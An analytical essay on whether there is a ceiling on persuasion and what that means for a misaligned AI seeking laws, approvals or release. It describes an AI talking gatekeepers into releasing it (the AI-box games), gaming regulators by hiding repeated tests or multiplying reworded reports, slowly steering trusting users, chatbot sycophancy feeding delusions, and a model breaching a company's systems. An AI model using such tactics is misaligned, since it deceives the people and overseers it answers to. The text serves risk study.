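# Whether a limit on persuasion limits what AI can achieve in politics and regulation

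## What would an upper bound on persuasion be, and why does it matter?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without payment, threat or force. An upper bound on persuasion, or ceiling, is the largest effect that any persuader, however skilled or intelligent, could have on a given listener through a given channel in a given amount of time. The ceiling is obvious in trivial cases, such as when the listener has left the room. The dispute is about ordinary conditions, where the listener pays attention and the speaker may be an AI system far more capable than any human.

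The upper bound matters because some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe depend on persuasion. They start with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system cannot act physically, so it needs people to give it a laboratory or a budget, exempt it from a safety rule or pass a new law. If it cannot pay or threaten them, its power is roughly whatever its words can get them to do. An AI confined to a chat window would have nearly as much power as the people it talks to if words could get them to do anything, but if the bound is low, extra intelligence stops helping at some point and the AI needs another way to get what it needs.

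A limit on persuasion would constrain AI most in politics and regulation, because laws and official decisions need people to agree to them. AI can do some other things without persuading anyone. In 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

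Some of the worry comes from inside the AI industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence (cited in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*). *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) warns that highly persuasive AI, once widespread, could change what people read and hear so much that it contributes to humans losing control of their own future.

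### Persuasion and its neighbours

Bargaining, bribery and coercion also use words. In bargaining, the speaker offers something in exchange. Bribery is a bargain in which an official sells a decision for private gain, and coercion replaces the offer with a threat or force. Unlike persuasion, all three depend on what the speaker can deliver, so the same words would fail without the money or the threatened harm. A limit on persuasion therefore wouldn't limit them, and an AI with a large bank account might get the law it wants with mediocre arguments.

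Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and it overlaps with persuasion. A lie about a drug's side effects is both, because it deceives people and changes their beliefs through communication alone. Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest argument, but the wider sense suits a question about power, since a misaligned AI would have no obvious reason to stay honest. The limit on honest argument could well be lower than the limit on persuasion in the wider sense.

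Deference is a borderline case of persuasion. A legislator who accepts an AI's draft amendment because its last fifty drafts were good is relying on the AI's track record rather than judging an argument. A limit on how persuasive arguments can be would leave this kind of influence mostly unaffected.

Persuasion also need not be intentional. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they purposely leave intent out of the definition. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him.

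### What a persuasive effect measures

In a typical experiment, people rate their attitude on a scale from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to hear a persuasive message or not, and then rate their attitude again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in the group that heard the message minus the average shift in the control group. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference is due to the message.

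Google DeepMind (2026) used a design of this kind to test for manipulation. It measured participants' attitudes, then assigned them to a baseline without AI, an AI condition with explicit steering, or an AI condition with non-explicit steering. Afterwards it measured their attitudes again and also looked at what they did. It distinguished efficacy, which is how well a model's manipulation attempts work, from propensity, which is how often the model makes them.

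The share of people who change their vote after a 10-point effect depends on where their support started, so it need not be 10%. Suppose people vote for a bill whenever their support is above 50, and a message raises everyone's support by 10 points. If everyone starts at 45, every vote changes, but no votes change if half the public starts at 20 and the other half at 80. If starting scores are spread evenly over the scale, about 10% of votes change, because about a tenth of the public starts between 40 and 50. The effect may also vary between people, since the average is still 10 points if a fifth of the audience shifts by 50 and the rest ignore the message.

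A shift on an opinion scale may also fail to change votes, because people who favour a bill may stay at home or vote based on another issue. Burtell and Woodside use a distinction from older psychology between opinions, which are a person's usual answers to specific questions, and attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid something. They think changes in attitude are more dangerous because attitudes are more closely tied to action. They also note that a listener can seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour.

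### Where a ceiling could sit

The phrase "a limit on persuasion" can refer to at least three things:

- a **conversation ceiling**, the most that one exchange can shift one listener;
- a **listener ceiling**, the most that any amount of contact over months or years can shift that listener;
- a **contest ceiling**, the most that persuasion can do to the outcome of a dispute over a law, rule or decision.

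These can come apart by a long way. Take the conversation and listener ceilings first, with invented numbers. Each conversation moves a listener by 10 points, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. The shift stands at 10 points after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and it creeps toward 20. In general, if each conversation adds $e$ points and a fraction $f$ fades in between, the shift approaches $e/f$. With $f$ at one tenth, the limit is 100 points, which is the whole scale. So an experiment that found a hard stop at 10 points per conversation would leave open whether a year of conversations yields a modest nudge or a convert. (The sum is generous to the persuader, since it assumes the tenth conversation has as much to add as the first.)

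The contest ceiling can be low even when the conversation ceiling is high. Suppose a law needs approval from five officials, any one of whom can stop it, and an AI talks privately with each. The AI wins over each official with probability 0.8, which would be an astonishing success rate with senior officials. If their decisions are independent, the law passes with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If an opponent also speaks to the officials and lowers each probability to one half, the law passes about 3% of the time.

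Limited persuasion is less of an obstacle if the AI only wants to block something, because it needs just one of the five officials to refuse. If it has a 20% chance of persuading each official to refuse, the probability of at least one refusal is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that the officials decide independently. If the other four follow the most senior official, persuading that one person may decide the outcome.

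Absolute persuasive power is the effect of a message compared with no message, while an advantage is the difference between a persuader's effect and a rival's effect on the same audience. In a contest, the advantage matters more. If the ceiling for a conversation is 12 points and practised human campaigners already reach 10, even the most intelligent persuader can lead them by at most two points per conversation.

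Even if there were an upper bound on how persuasive a conversation can be, AI could still make more conversations possible. Burtell and Woodside expect AI to shift persuasive power toward whoever has AI expertise, money, personal data or fewer legal restrictions. They point out that campaigns now spend heavily on door-knocking, which an AI could replace with personal conversations with millions of people at once. Neither effect requires AI to be more persuasive in any single conversation than a good human canvasser.

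### How persuasive is "very persuasive"?

People who argue about AI persuasion often have different strengths in mind. An informal scale from 2026 helps to keep them apart. It has five levels:

1. **Subhuman.** The AI persuades on some matters, such as a well-supported idea it is explaining, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman.
2. **Ordinary human.** It does about as well as an acquaintance who badly wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership.
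3. **Charismatic leader.** It matches the most persuasive people in history and can give listeners goals they would never have chosen.
4. **Hypnotic.** It has a much stronger effect than any human, though still a bounded one. One version applies a charismatic leader's pull to a great many people at once, with a different pitch for each. The other gets individuals to do things they would normally never do, by means nobody can follow.
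5. **Arbitrary control.** It can produce any action the listener's body is capable of.

"Superpersuasion" means persuasion well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, so the word fits levels four and five. People disagree about whether anything above level three is possible.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a scale with more practical consequences. It named persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk that the company would track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It set four levels of risk for each category.

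| Level | What the model's output can match | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are everywhere and do little |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Comparable to hiring a huge, cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
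| Critical | Enough to get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that runs against their own interest | A superhuman threat, usable for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Under the rules for these levels, OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that scored above High.

The lower levels of the two scales match fairly well. Medium is close to the ordinary human, and High is close to the charismatic leader. Critical falls somewhere in level four, and the phrase "almost anyone" makes it very demanding, since a persuader that could ruin one listener in ten would not qualify. OpenAI's definition also takes effort into account. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, and a model could make persuasion up to its own level nearly effortless. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative,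 which seems right, since no one has an effect size for a country-wide change agent. Both scales describe power over listeners and leave out opponents, so a model's level on either scale is not enough to predict how it would do in a contest.

### Dropping the category, and bringing some of it back

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. By then its recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), one step below the level that would have blocked a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives several reasons. The company already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates misuse. It thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws that let people trace where content came from. It also says persuasion risks do not fit its new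 criteria for inclusion, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (out of reach with older tools) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

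*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the change. An anonymous safety researcher from outside the company found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clearly defined danger than a chemical weapon. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected that the decision ignores context, because persuasion might be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Her objection implies that the ceiling on persuasion varies between listeners, so a low average can hide the people most at risk.

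The sharpest objection comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He grants that harm from persuasion is not instantaneous and is in theory reversible, but he thinks this is beside the point. An AI at the Critical level could presumably convince the people who talk to it of anything, including that it was not at the Critical level. Reversing a harm requires someone to notice it, and such an AI could keep people from noticing. How worrying this is should depend on the upper bound. OpenAI's position is defensible if persuasion tops out around the level of a charismatic leader, which societies have some practice at recovering from, but not if the Critical level is attainable.

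OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among its systemic risks and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets graded tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release rather than test them beforehand.

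Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the company had built new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) still marks the threshold as exploratory. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. That wording covers repeated contact, so the threshold is closer to the listener ceiling than to the conversation ceiling, and it requires consequences as well as changed minds. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft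 of such a model, reasoning that the harm would unfold slowly and that society can defend itself.

It also places the threshold under misuse, meaning harm by people who get hold of the model's abilities. A misaligned AI that argues for its own ends falls under a different part of the framework, whose thresholds cover stealth, the AI's awareness of its own situation and the automation of AI research, but not persuasion.

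## Could an AI persuade anyone of anything?

People have mostly argued about very strong persuasion in blog posts, interviews and forum threads, using examples and analogies more than data. Believers in superpersuasion usually mean that an AI could win over most people on most matters, while sceptics tend to attack the idea that it could get anyone to do anything. The two sides often don't conflict, because someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

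Altman's prediction is closer to the first. In his post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he adds that superhuman persuasion arriving early may lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gives no argument in the post, and his prediction is about which abilities arrive first rather than how far persuasion can go. Some people expect the opposite order. Humans evolved to persuade each other, so good human persuaders may already be near the limit, whereas humans did not evolve to prove theorems. A computer can also check a proof immediately, but finding out whether a conversation changed someone's mind requires a person and takes time, so an AI gets much less practice at persuasion.

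### Arguments for very strong persuasion

One argument for highly persuasive AI is that different people are susceptible to different persuaders. Salespeople, preachers and cult leaders each succeed with some people but fail with most. If most people are susceptible to somebody, an AI that could copy every style and pick the right one for each listener would persuade more people than any single human could.

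Suppose ten speakers each win over a different 4% of the public. An AI that matched all ten would win over 40%, ten times as many as any one speaker. But it would do no better with any listener than the best human for that listener, and the other 60% would stay unmoved. So the argument supports superpersuasion but not unlimited persuasion. It also assumes that each speaker's style would still work when an AI copies it. An AI can copy only the words, and people may listen to a preacher because he has spent years in their town, or to a sister because she is their sister.

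A second argument is that an AI could build a model of the listener, test thousands of messages on it and send the one that works best. The AI only needs to predict which arguments tend to work on which sorts of people, and AI companies hold huge archives of conversations, in some of which users state an opinion and later drop it. The usual objection, that brains are too complicated to predict, applies to simulating a brain, which this method doesn't require. In a simulation, small differences in a person's state might grow until the forecast is useless, as with weather, and a conversation reveals little of what is going on inside the brain.

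Even a good model would give diminishing returns. Suppose the true effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and the model's predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true effects. If the AI sends the message with the highest predicted effect out of $n$, it can expect to beat an average message by $\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$ points, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. With $\sigma = 2$ and a perfect model, the best of a thousand messages beats the average by about 6.5 points and the best of a million by about 9.7. A thousand times more searching adds about three points, and a correlation of 0.5 would halve all of these gains. (The sum assumes that there are no freak messages with enormous effects. Whether such messages exist is a large part of the dispute.)

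Personal data would improve an AI's model of its listener. An AI with access to years of someone's messages might know them better than their friends do, and some people think it could then talk them into things they couldn't talk themselves into. Sceptics doubt that people differ enough for this to matter much. Advertisers and religions already tailor their appeals to groups, and replacing a hundred audience profiles with a separate pitch for each person may add little. Knowing a listener also helps less when the conclusion is bad for them. An AI that knew everything about a fisherman could find the best available argument for a fishing quota, but he might still lose his boat because of the quota.

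A persuader can also exploit inconsistent preferences. A voter may want lower taxes, better hospitals and less public debt at the same time. An AI could win that voter's support for a tax cut by talking about taxes, or for a tax rise by talking about hospitals. Human politicians do this constantly. But the voter still has no reason to back a policy that serves none of the three aims, and an opponent can use the same inconsistency to win the voter back.

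The most ambitious argument that an AI could persuade anyone of anything compares brains with artificial neural networks. Someone who has a network's internal numbers can calculate a small change to its input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that produces an output of their choice. If brains work similarly, some sequence of words or sounds might trigger a particular action. But these attacks usually require access to the network's internals or a great many trials, and a conversation provides neither. Scientists have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating specific neurons, but they had to insert light-sensitive proteins and shine light on the exposed brain. A seizure is also a crude breakdown of brain function, very different from a coordinated action such as signing a permit.

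### Arguments for a ceiling

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that he was confident no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had already accepted that manipulation has limits, but pointed out that nobody knows exactly where they are.

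Caplan is very probably right about the ten words. But his example combines a tiny message with about the most extreme request possible, so it doesn't show what an AI could do with a year of conversation and a smaller request. trevor1, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks some passage of about 50 to 200 words would convince over 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could write it. He doesn't produce the passage. He and Caplan could both be right, because trevor1's claim is about a belief people can hold without giving up much, and it allows for nearly 70% of them to remain unconvinced.

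A related argument is that an AI that can only write lacks much of what human persuaders use. It can't hand over money, offer a job or build rapport in person. Similarly, a chess program far better than any human would probably lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. This limitation is shrinking, since AI systems now produce speech, images and video, and they can also ask a charming human to speak for them. But someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still end the conversation without worrying about hurt feelings the next time they meet.

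Hypnotists depend on suggestible people in a receptive setting and can't get their subjects to do anything they like, so hypnosis is weak evidence that words can bypass the will. Some people suspect that the subjects are playing along. Selling may be similar. Sceptics think that, beyond a modest level of skill, a salesperson's success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If they are right, that counts against unlimited persuasion. But an AI could make a vast number of attempts, which would help it when it needs only some people to agree and it doesn't matter which.

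Charismatic leaders are disputed evidence that extraordinary persuasion exists, because circumstances may explain much of their success. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and tsarina, who believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, but others at court resisted him and eventually murdered him. Few famous politicians have repeated their rise in a very different setting. The usual counterexample is Lyndon Johnson, whom his biographer Robert Caro portrays as extraordinarily talented at politics. If talent explains most of such careers, an AI might acquire it and use it everywhere, but more intelligence would help much less if circumstances matter more.

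Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, gives the sceptical view an evolutionary basis in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Communication survives only if listeners benefit from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. People who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. Mercier therefore thinks humans evolved what he calls open vigilance, which means they compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable and whose interests match their own. He also argues that when these abilities fail, people become more stubborn, because they fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs. If so, an AI could not persuade people simply by exhausting or confusing them.

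People do believe absurd things, which is an obvious difficulty for Mercier. He answers that they mostly accept falsehoods that suit them and do them little harm, and that they seldom act on these beliefs. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children, but only one man went there with a rifle to free them.

People evolved this kind of vigilance against human persuaders, and some of the cues it relies on may fail with AI. A patient, attentive reply of six hundred words suggests that a human correspondent cares, but an AI can write one with almost no effort. Mercier's account also allows for people deferring to a source that has been reliable, and an AI could be right for a year before it misled anyone. His case is therefore much stronger against sudden conversion by a stranger than against slow influence by a trusted assistant.

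### The AI-box experiments

People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that a dangerous AI would be harmless in a sealed computer because its keepers could always refuse to let it out. In 2002 he tested the claim with a game, offering to play the AI over a private text chat while a sceptic played the gatekeeper.

The first two games had only two agreed rules, a minimum length of two hours and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and says he had followed the AI player's rules from the start. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may lie and may decide the result of any test inside the story, so if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the cure works. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and it wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. Neither player may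 reveal anything about the game except the result.

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, who gave up $10 and $20 by releasing him. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, played after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. Tuxedage, a later player, won a game as the AI, then played two more for money to see whether he had been lucky, and lost both.

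Three wins out of five is a surprisingly good record for a human pretending to be a superintelligence, but it is very little data. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were also all volunteers with an interest in the question. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments makes them even harder to interpret. He kept the transcripts private because he didn't want people to read one and decide that they would have held out. He says he used no clever trick and no bribe. But without transcripts, nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers came to want a dangerous AI released, or gave in for a reason that only makes sense in a game, such as the publicity Yudkowsky's win would bring to AI risk. A real gatekeeper would have far more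 to lose, but would also have to hold out for years against an AI that was cleverer than Yudkowsky and could offer real cures for diseases.

The games do undermine the common argument that an AI couldn't persuade people if they can't imagine what it would say. Before the second game, McFadzean said he couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make him release it, and then he released a human playing the AI. Yudkowsky argues that failing to think of a convincing argument doesn't show that none exists. He also suggested a version in which the AI must win over a committee, which would be the closest to lawmaking, but he left it for others to try.

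### Delusions and chatbots

By October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. By then journalists had reported many cases of "AI psychosis", in which heavy users of chatbots developed delusions. A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence doesn't shift, so these cases look like extreme persuasion.

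Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, which the users or their families considered harmful. An AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and over 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). One user tried to found a church, and another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

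These logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbots. Moore and colleagues recruited people who already reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample has no comparison group. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Another review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. Other causes are often present too. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had set off the episode.

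Documented cases of chatbots worsening psychosis are rare. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the 28 had some psychiatric history, although 17 were in their first psychotic episode.

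The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had mentioned AI, and it missed people who never sought care. Bergson and colleagues compare their figure with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 70,000 people for every hundred million users, but it counts everyone who shows such signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them.

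The problem also persists in models newer than those that first drew attention to it. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 test conversations from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that current chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

The cases show that long contact with a chatbot can accompany changes in belief far beyond anything Caplan's ten words could do, but the chatbots weren't steering toward a goal. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a vulnerable user's tendencies combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and fabrications. On that account, the user supplies the direction and the chatbot agrees. A misaligned AI would need to choose the direction itself, perhaps by agreeing for months and then steering a little, and the cases don't show how often that would work.

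### Which levels remain open

There is very little reason to believe in arbitrary control, the top of the five-level scale. It needs the kind of access to a brain that attackers have to an artificial network, which a conversation doesn't provide. The version of level four that works by incomprehensible means is harder to dismiss, because nobody can list all the messages a greater intelligence might find, but there is no good evidence for it either. Hypnosis is weak support, and the AI-box games would be better support if their transcripts were public.

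The other version of level four, personalised charisma on a mass scale, seems genuinely open. It requires no new kind of influence, only that charisma is a skill an AI can learn and that it works without a body or a shared history. Level three is open for the same reason. (An AI may not need either level to win a political dispute, but that is a separate argument.)

So an AI probably couldn't persuade anyone of anything, but it may well be able to persuade many people of many things. How much that helps it depends on whether it can choose its audience. Suppose again that 40% of people would yield to one style of persuasion or another. In a country of 100 million, the AI could find 40 million supporters. If it needed five particular officials, and each had an independent 40% chance of being susceptible, it would have about a 1% chance of winning over all five.

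## What limits does the listener's own reasoning set?

Arguments about superpersuasion rest mostly on examples, but economists have used mathematics to study the narrower question of how much the best possible persuader could achieve with a listener who reasons well. Their models describe an opinion as a probability. The prior is the probability a listener gives a claim before hearing a message, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule is the correct way to get from the prior to the posterior. The listener multiplies the prior of each possibility by how likely the message would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

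### The limit for a listener who updates correctly

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

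The prosecutor can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt if she updates correctly, because a correct updater's average posterior equals her prior. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and a test comes back positive for all the guilty and for 70 of the innocent. The judge's posterior is 300/370, or 81%, for the 370 who test positive, and zero for the other 630. The average over all 1,000 is still 30%, her prior. Any other test would give the same average, because a test only sorts the defendants into groups and can't change how many are guilty.

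Now let $p$ be the prior, $t$ the posterior at which the listener acts, and $q$ the probability that she ends up acting, with $p$ below $t$. When she acts, her posterior is at least $t$. When she doesn't, it is at least zero. Her average posterior is therefore at least $qt$, and since that average equals $p$,

$$qt \le p, \quad\text{so}\quad q \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

The limit on the judge's conviction rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor can reach it with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 600 of every 1,000 defendants, and 300 of those convicted are innocent. She knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to each report that points to guilt. If the investigation always revealed the truth,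 she would convict only 30%.

A sceptical regulator is much harder to persuade. Suppose she thinks a new product has a 5% chance of being safe and will approve it only if that chance rises to 90%. Theچhighest possible chance of approval is then 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%. A test that always gave the right answer would win approval 5% of the time, so even the best selection of evidence adds only about half a percentage point.

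The limit is stricter still if the persuader is arguing for something false, as a misaligned AI might. Of 1,000 such products, 50 are safe and 950 are unsafe. If at least 90% of approved products must be safe, the regulator can approve all 50 safe ones and only five or six unsafe ones. An unsafe product therefore has at most a 0.6% chance of approval, compared with a 43% chance of conviction for an innocent defendant. A safe product could always win approval. The bound of $p/t$ is an average over the cases the listener thinks possible, so it doesn't stop an AI from convincing a sceptic of something true that it can prove.

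More conversations don't help persuade a listener who updates her beliefs correctly. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) explains that a single message to such a listener can produce the same spread of posterior beliefs as any sequence of messages. On any one question, the conversation ceiling and the listener ceiling are therefore the same for her.

### Talk that the listener can't check

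The prosecutor has to report real results. If he could say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk, he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener gives the persuader a larger gain than their set-up does, so the limit $p/t$ also applies to cheap talk, which usually achieves less.

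*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk between people whose interests partly agree. It finds that the better-informed speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a hospital needs between 0 and 100 extra nurses, with every number equally likely. The ministry wants to fund the exact number, while the hospital always wants ten more than it needs. If the ministry believed exact figures, the hospital would inflate them. A vaguer report can be honest. If the hospital says "few" when it needs under 30 and "many" otherwise, the ministry funds the midpoints, 15 or 65. A hospital that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both. One that needs fewer prefers 15 and one that needs more prefers 65, so no hospital gains by lying. If the hospital always wanted at least 25 more nurses than it needed, even these vague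 reports would not be credible, and the ministry would ignore them.

When speaker and listener have completely opposed interests, cheap talk has the same result as meaningless babble, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free lying and enforced honesty as two ends of a continuum, and most real communication is somewhere between them. An AI that can only type has little power over a rational listener who knows its aims conflict with hers, unless she can check what it tells her.

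### What happens when the assumptions fail

The bound of $p/t$ assumes that the listener's aims are fixed, that she knows where the evidence came from, and that she updates correctly. A persuader can gain if any of these assumptions fails.

**Fixed aims.** The threshold $t$ depends on how bad the listener thinks each kind of mistake is. A regulator who thinks a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal should approve a product only if she is at least 90% sure it is safe. If an AI convinces her that the two mistakes are equally bad, her threshold drops to 50% and the limit rises from 5.6% to 10%. To get approval without any evidence, the AI would have to convince her that refusing a safe product is 19 times as bad as approving an unsafe one. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes changing what people want, but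 persuasion in the wider sense includes it.

A regulator can be misled if she doesn't know how many tests a company ran. Suppose she trusts a test that passes every safe product and 0.6% of unsafe ones. If the company secretly runs it 100 times on each product and reports only a pass, over 40% of unsafe products will get through, assuming the errors are independent. She will approve nearly half of all products while believing that she is being very strict. If she knew how many tests there were, she could treat a missing result as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the persuader hide results makes no difference if the listener knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he reports. They point out that major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone, which makes secret repeats harder.

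**Correct updating.** People often give too little weight to what they knew before, an error called base-rate neglect. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, uses a standard rule for it, in which the listener raises her prior odds to a power $\alpha$ before combining them with the evidence. A correct updater has $\alpha = 1$, and someone who ignores the prior entirely has $\alpha = 0$. Applying the rule to the judge and the regulator gives these limits for a single message:

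| Weight on the prior | Judge convicts at most | Regulator approves at most |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 60% | 5.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 76% | 7.4% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 100% | 16% |

The regulator's demanding threshold protects her even if she forgets everything she knew about such products. In Kobayashi's model, this error also moves the judge's belief toward 50% in a round when the prosecutor reveals nothing, which makes her easier to convince in the next round. With $\alpha = 0.5$, one such round raises the conviction rate from 76% to about 87%.

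Some reasoning errors make a listener harder to persuade. A judge who moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior needs evidence that would justify a 70% belief in guilt, so a single investigation can get at most 43% of defendants convicted. But she also still gives guilt a 15% chance after evidence that clears the defendant, so a second investigation can raise the total to about 45%. Azrieli and Das prove that a persuader facing this kind of listener gains from several rounds, but that his power stays limited no matter how many he uses.

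The limit disappears if the listener commits correlation neglect, which means treating repeated information as independent. Azrieli and Das cite a 2022 result by Levy and colleagues that a persuader can use this error to produce any pattern of beliefs he likes. Suppose a study comes out well for every safe product and for 90% of unsafe ones, so a good result is very weak evidence of safety. An AI writes 49 reports on this one study, all stating the result truthfully but with different wording and emphasis. A regulator who takes them for 49 separate studies will count the same weak evidence 49 times, and her belief that the product is safe will pass 90%. She will approve about 90% of all products.

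The model also assumes that the listener's prior covers a complete list of possibilities. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion that applies the model to AI, includes the objection that nobody can list every possible state of the world. Two states are enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a product is safe. But an AI might raise a possibility that the listener had never considered, and the bound can't be calculated for a claim to which she had never assigned a probability.

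### Persuasion by reinterpreting known facts

A listener who updates correctly has already worked out what every fact she knows implies, so only new evidence can change her mind. But real people often change their minds when someone explains facts they already knew. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies this kind of persuasion. In its model, the persuader offers an interpretation, an account of how likely the known facts would be under each possible state of the world. The listener has a default interpretation, and she switches if the new one makes the facts at least as likely.

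This rule also produces a bound. Call the facts $h$, and let $D$ be the probability that the default interpretation gave them. Under the new interpretation, Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief in a state as

$$\text{posterior} = \frac{\Pr(h \mid \text{state}) \times \text{prior}}{\Pr(h)}.$$

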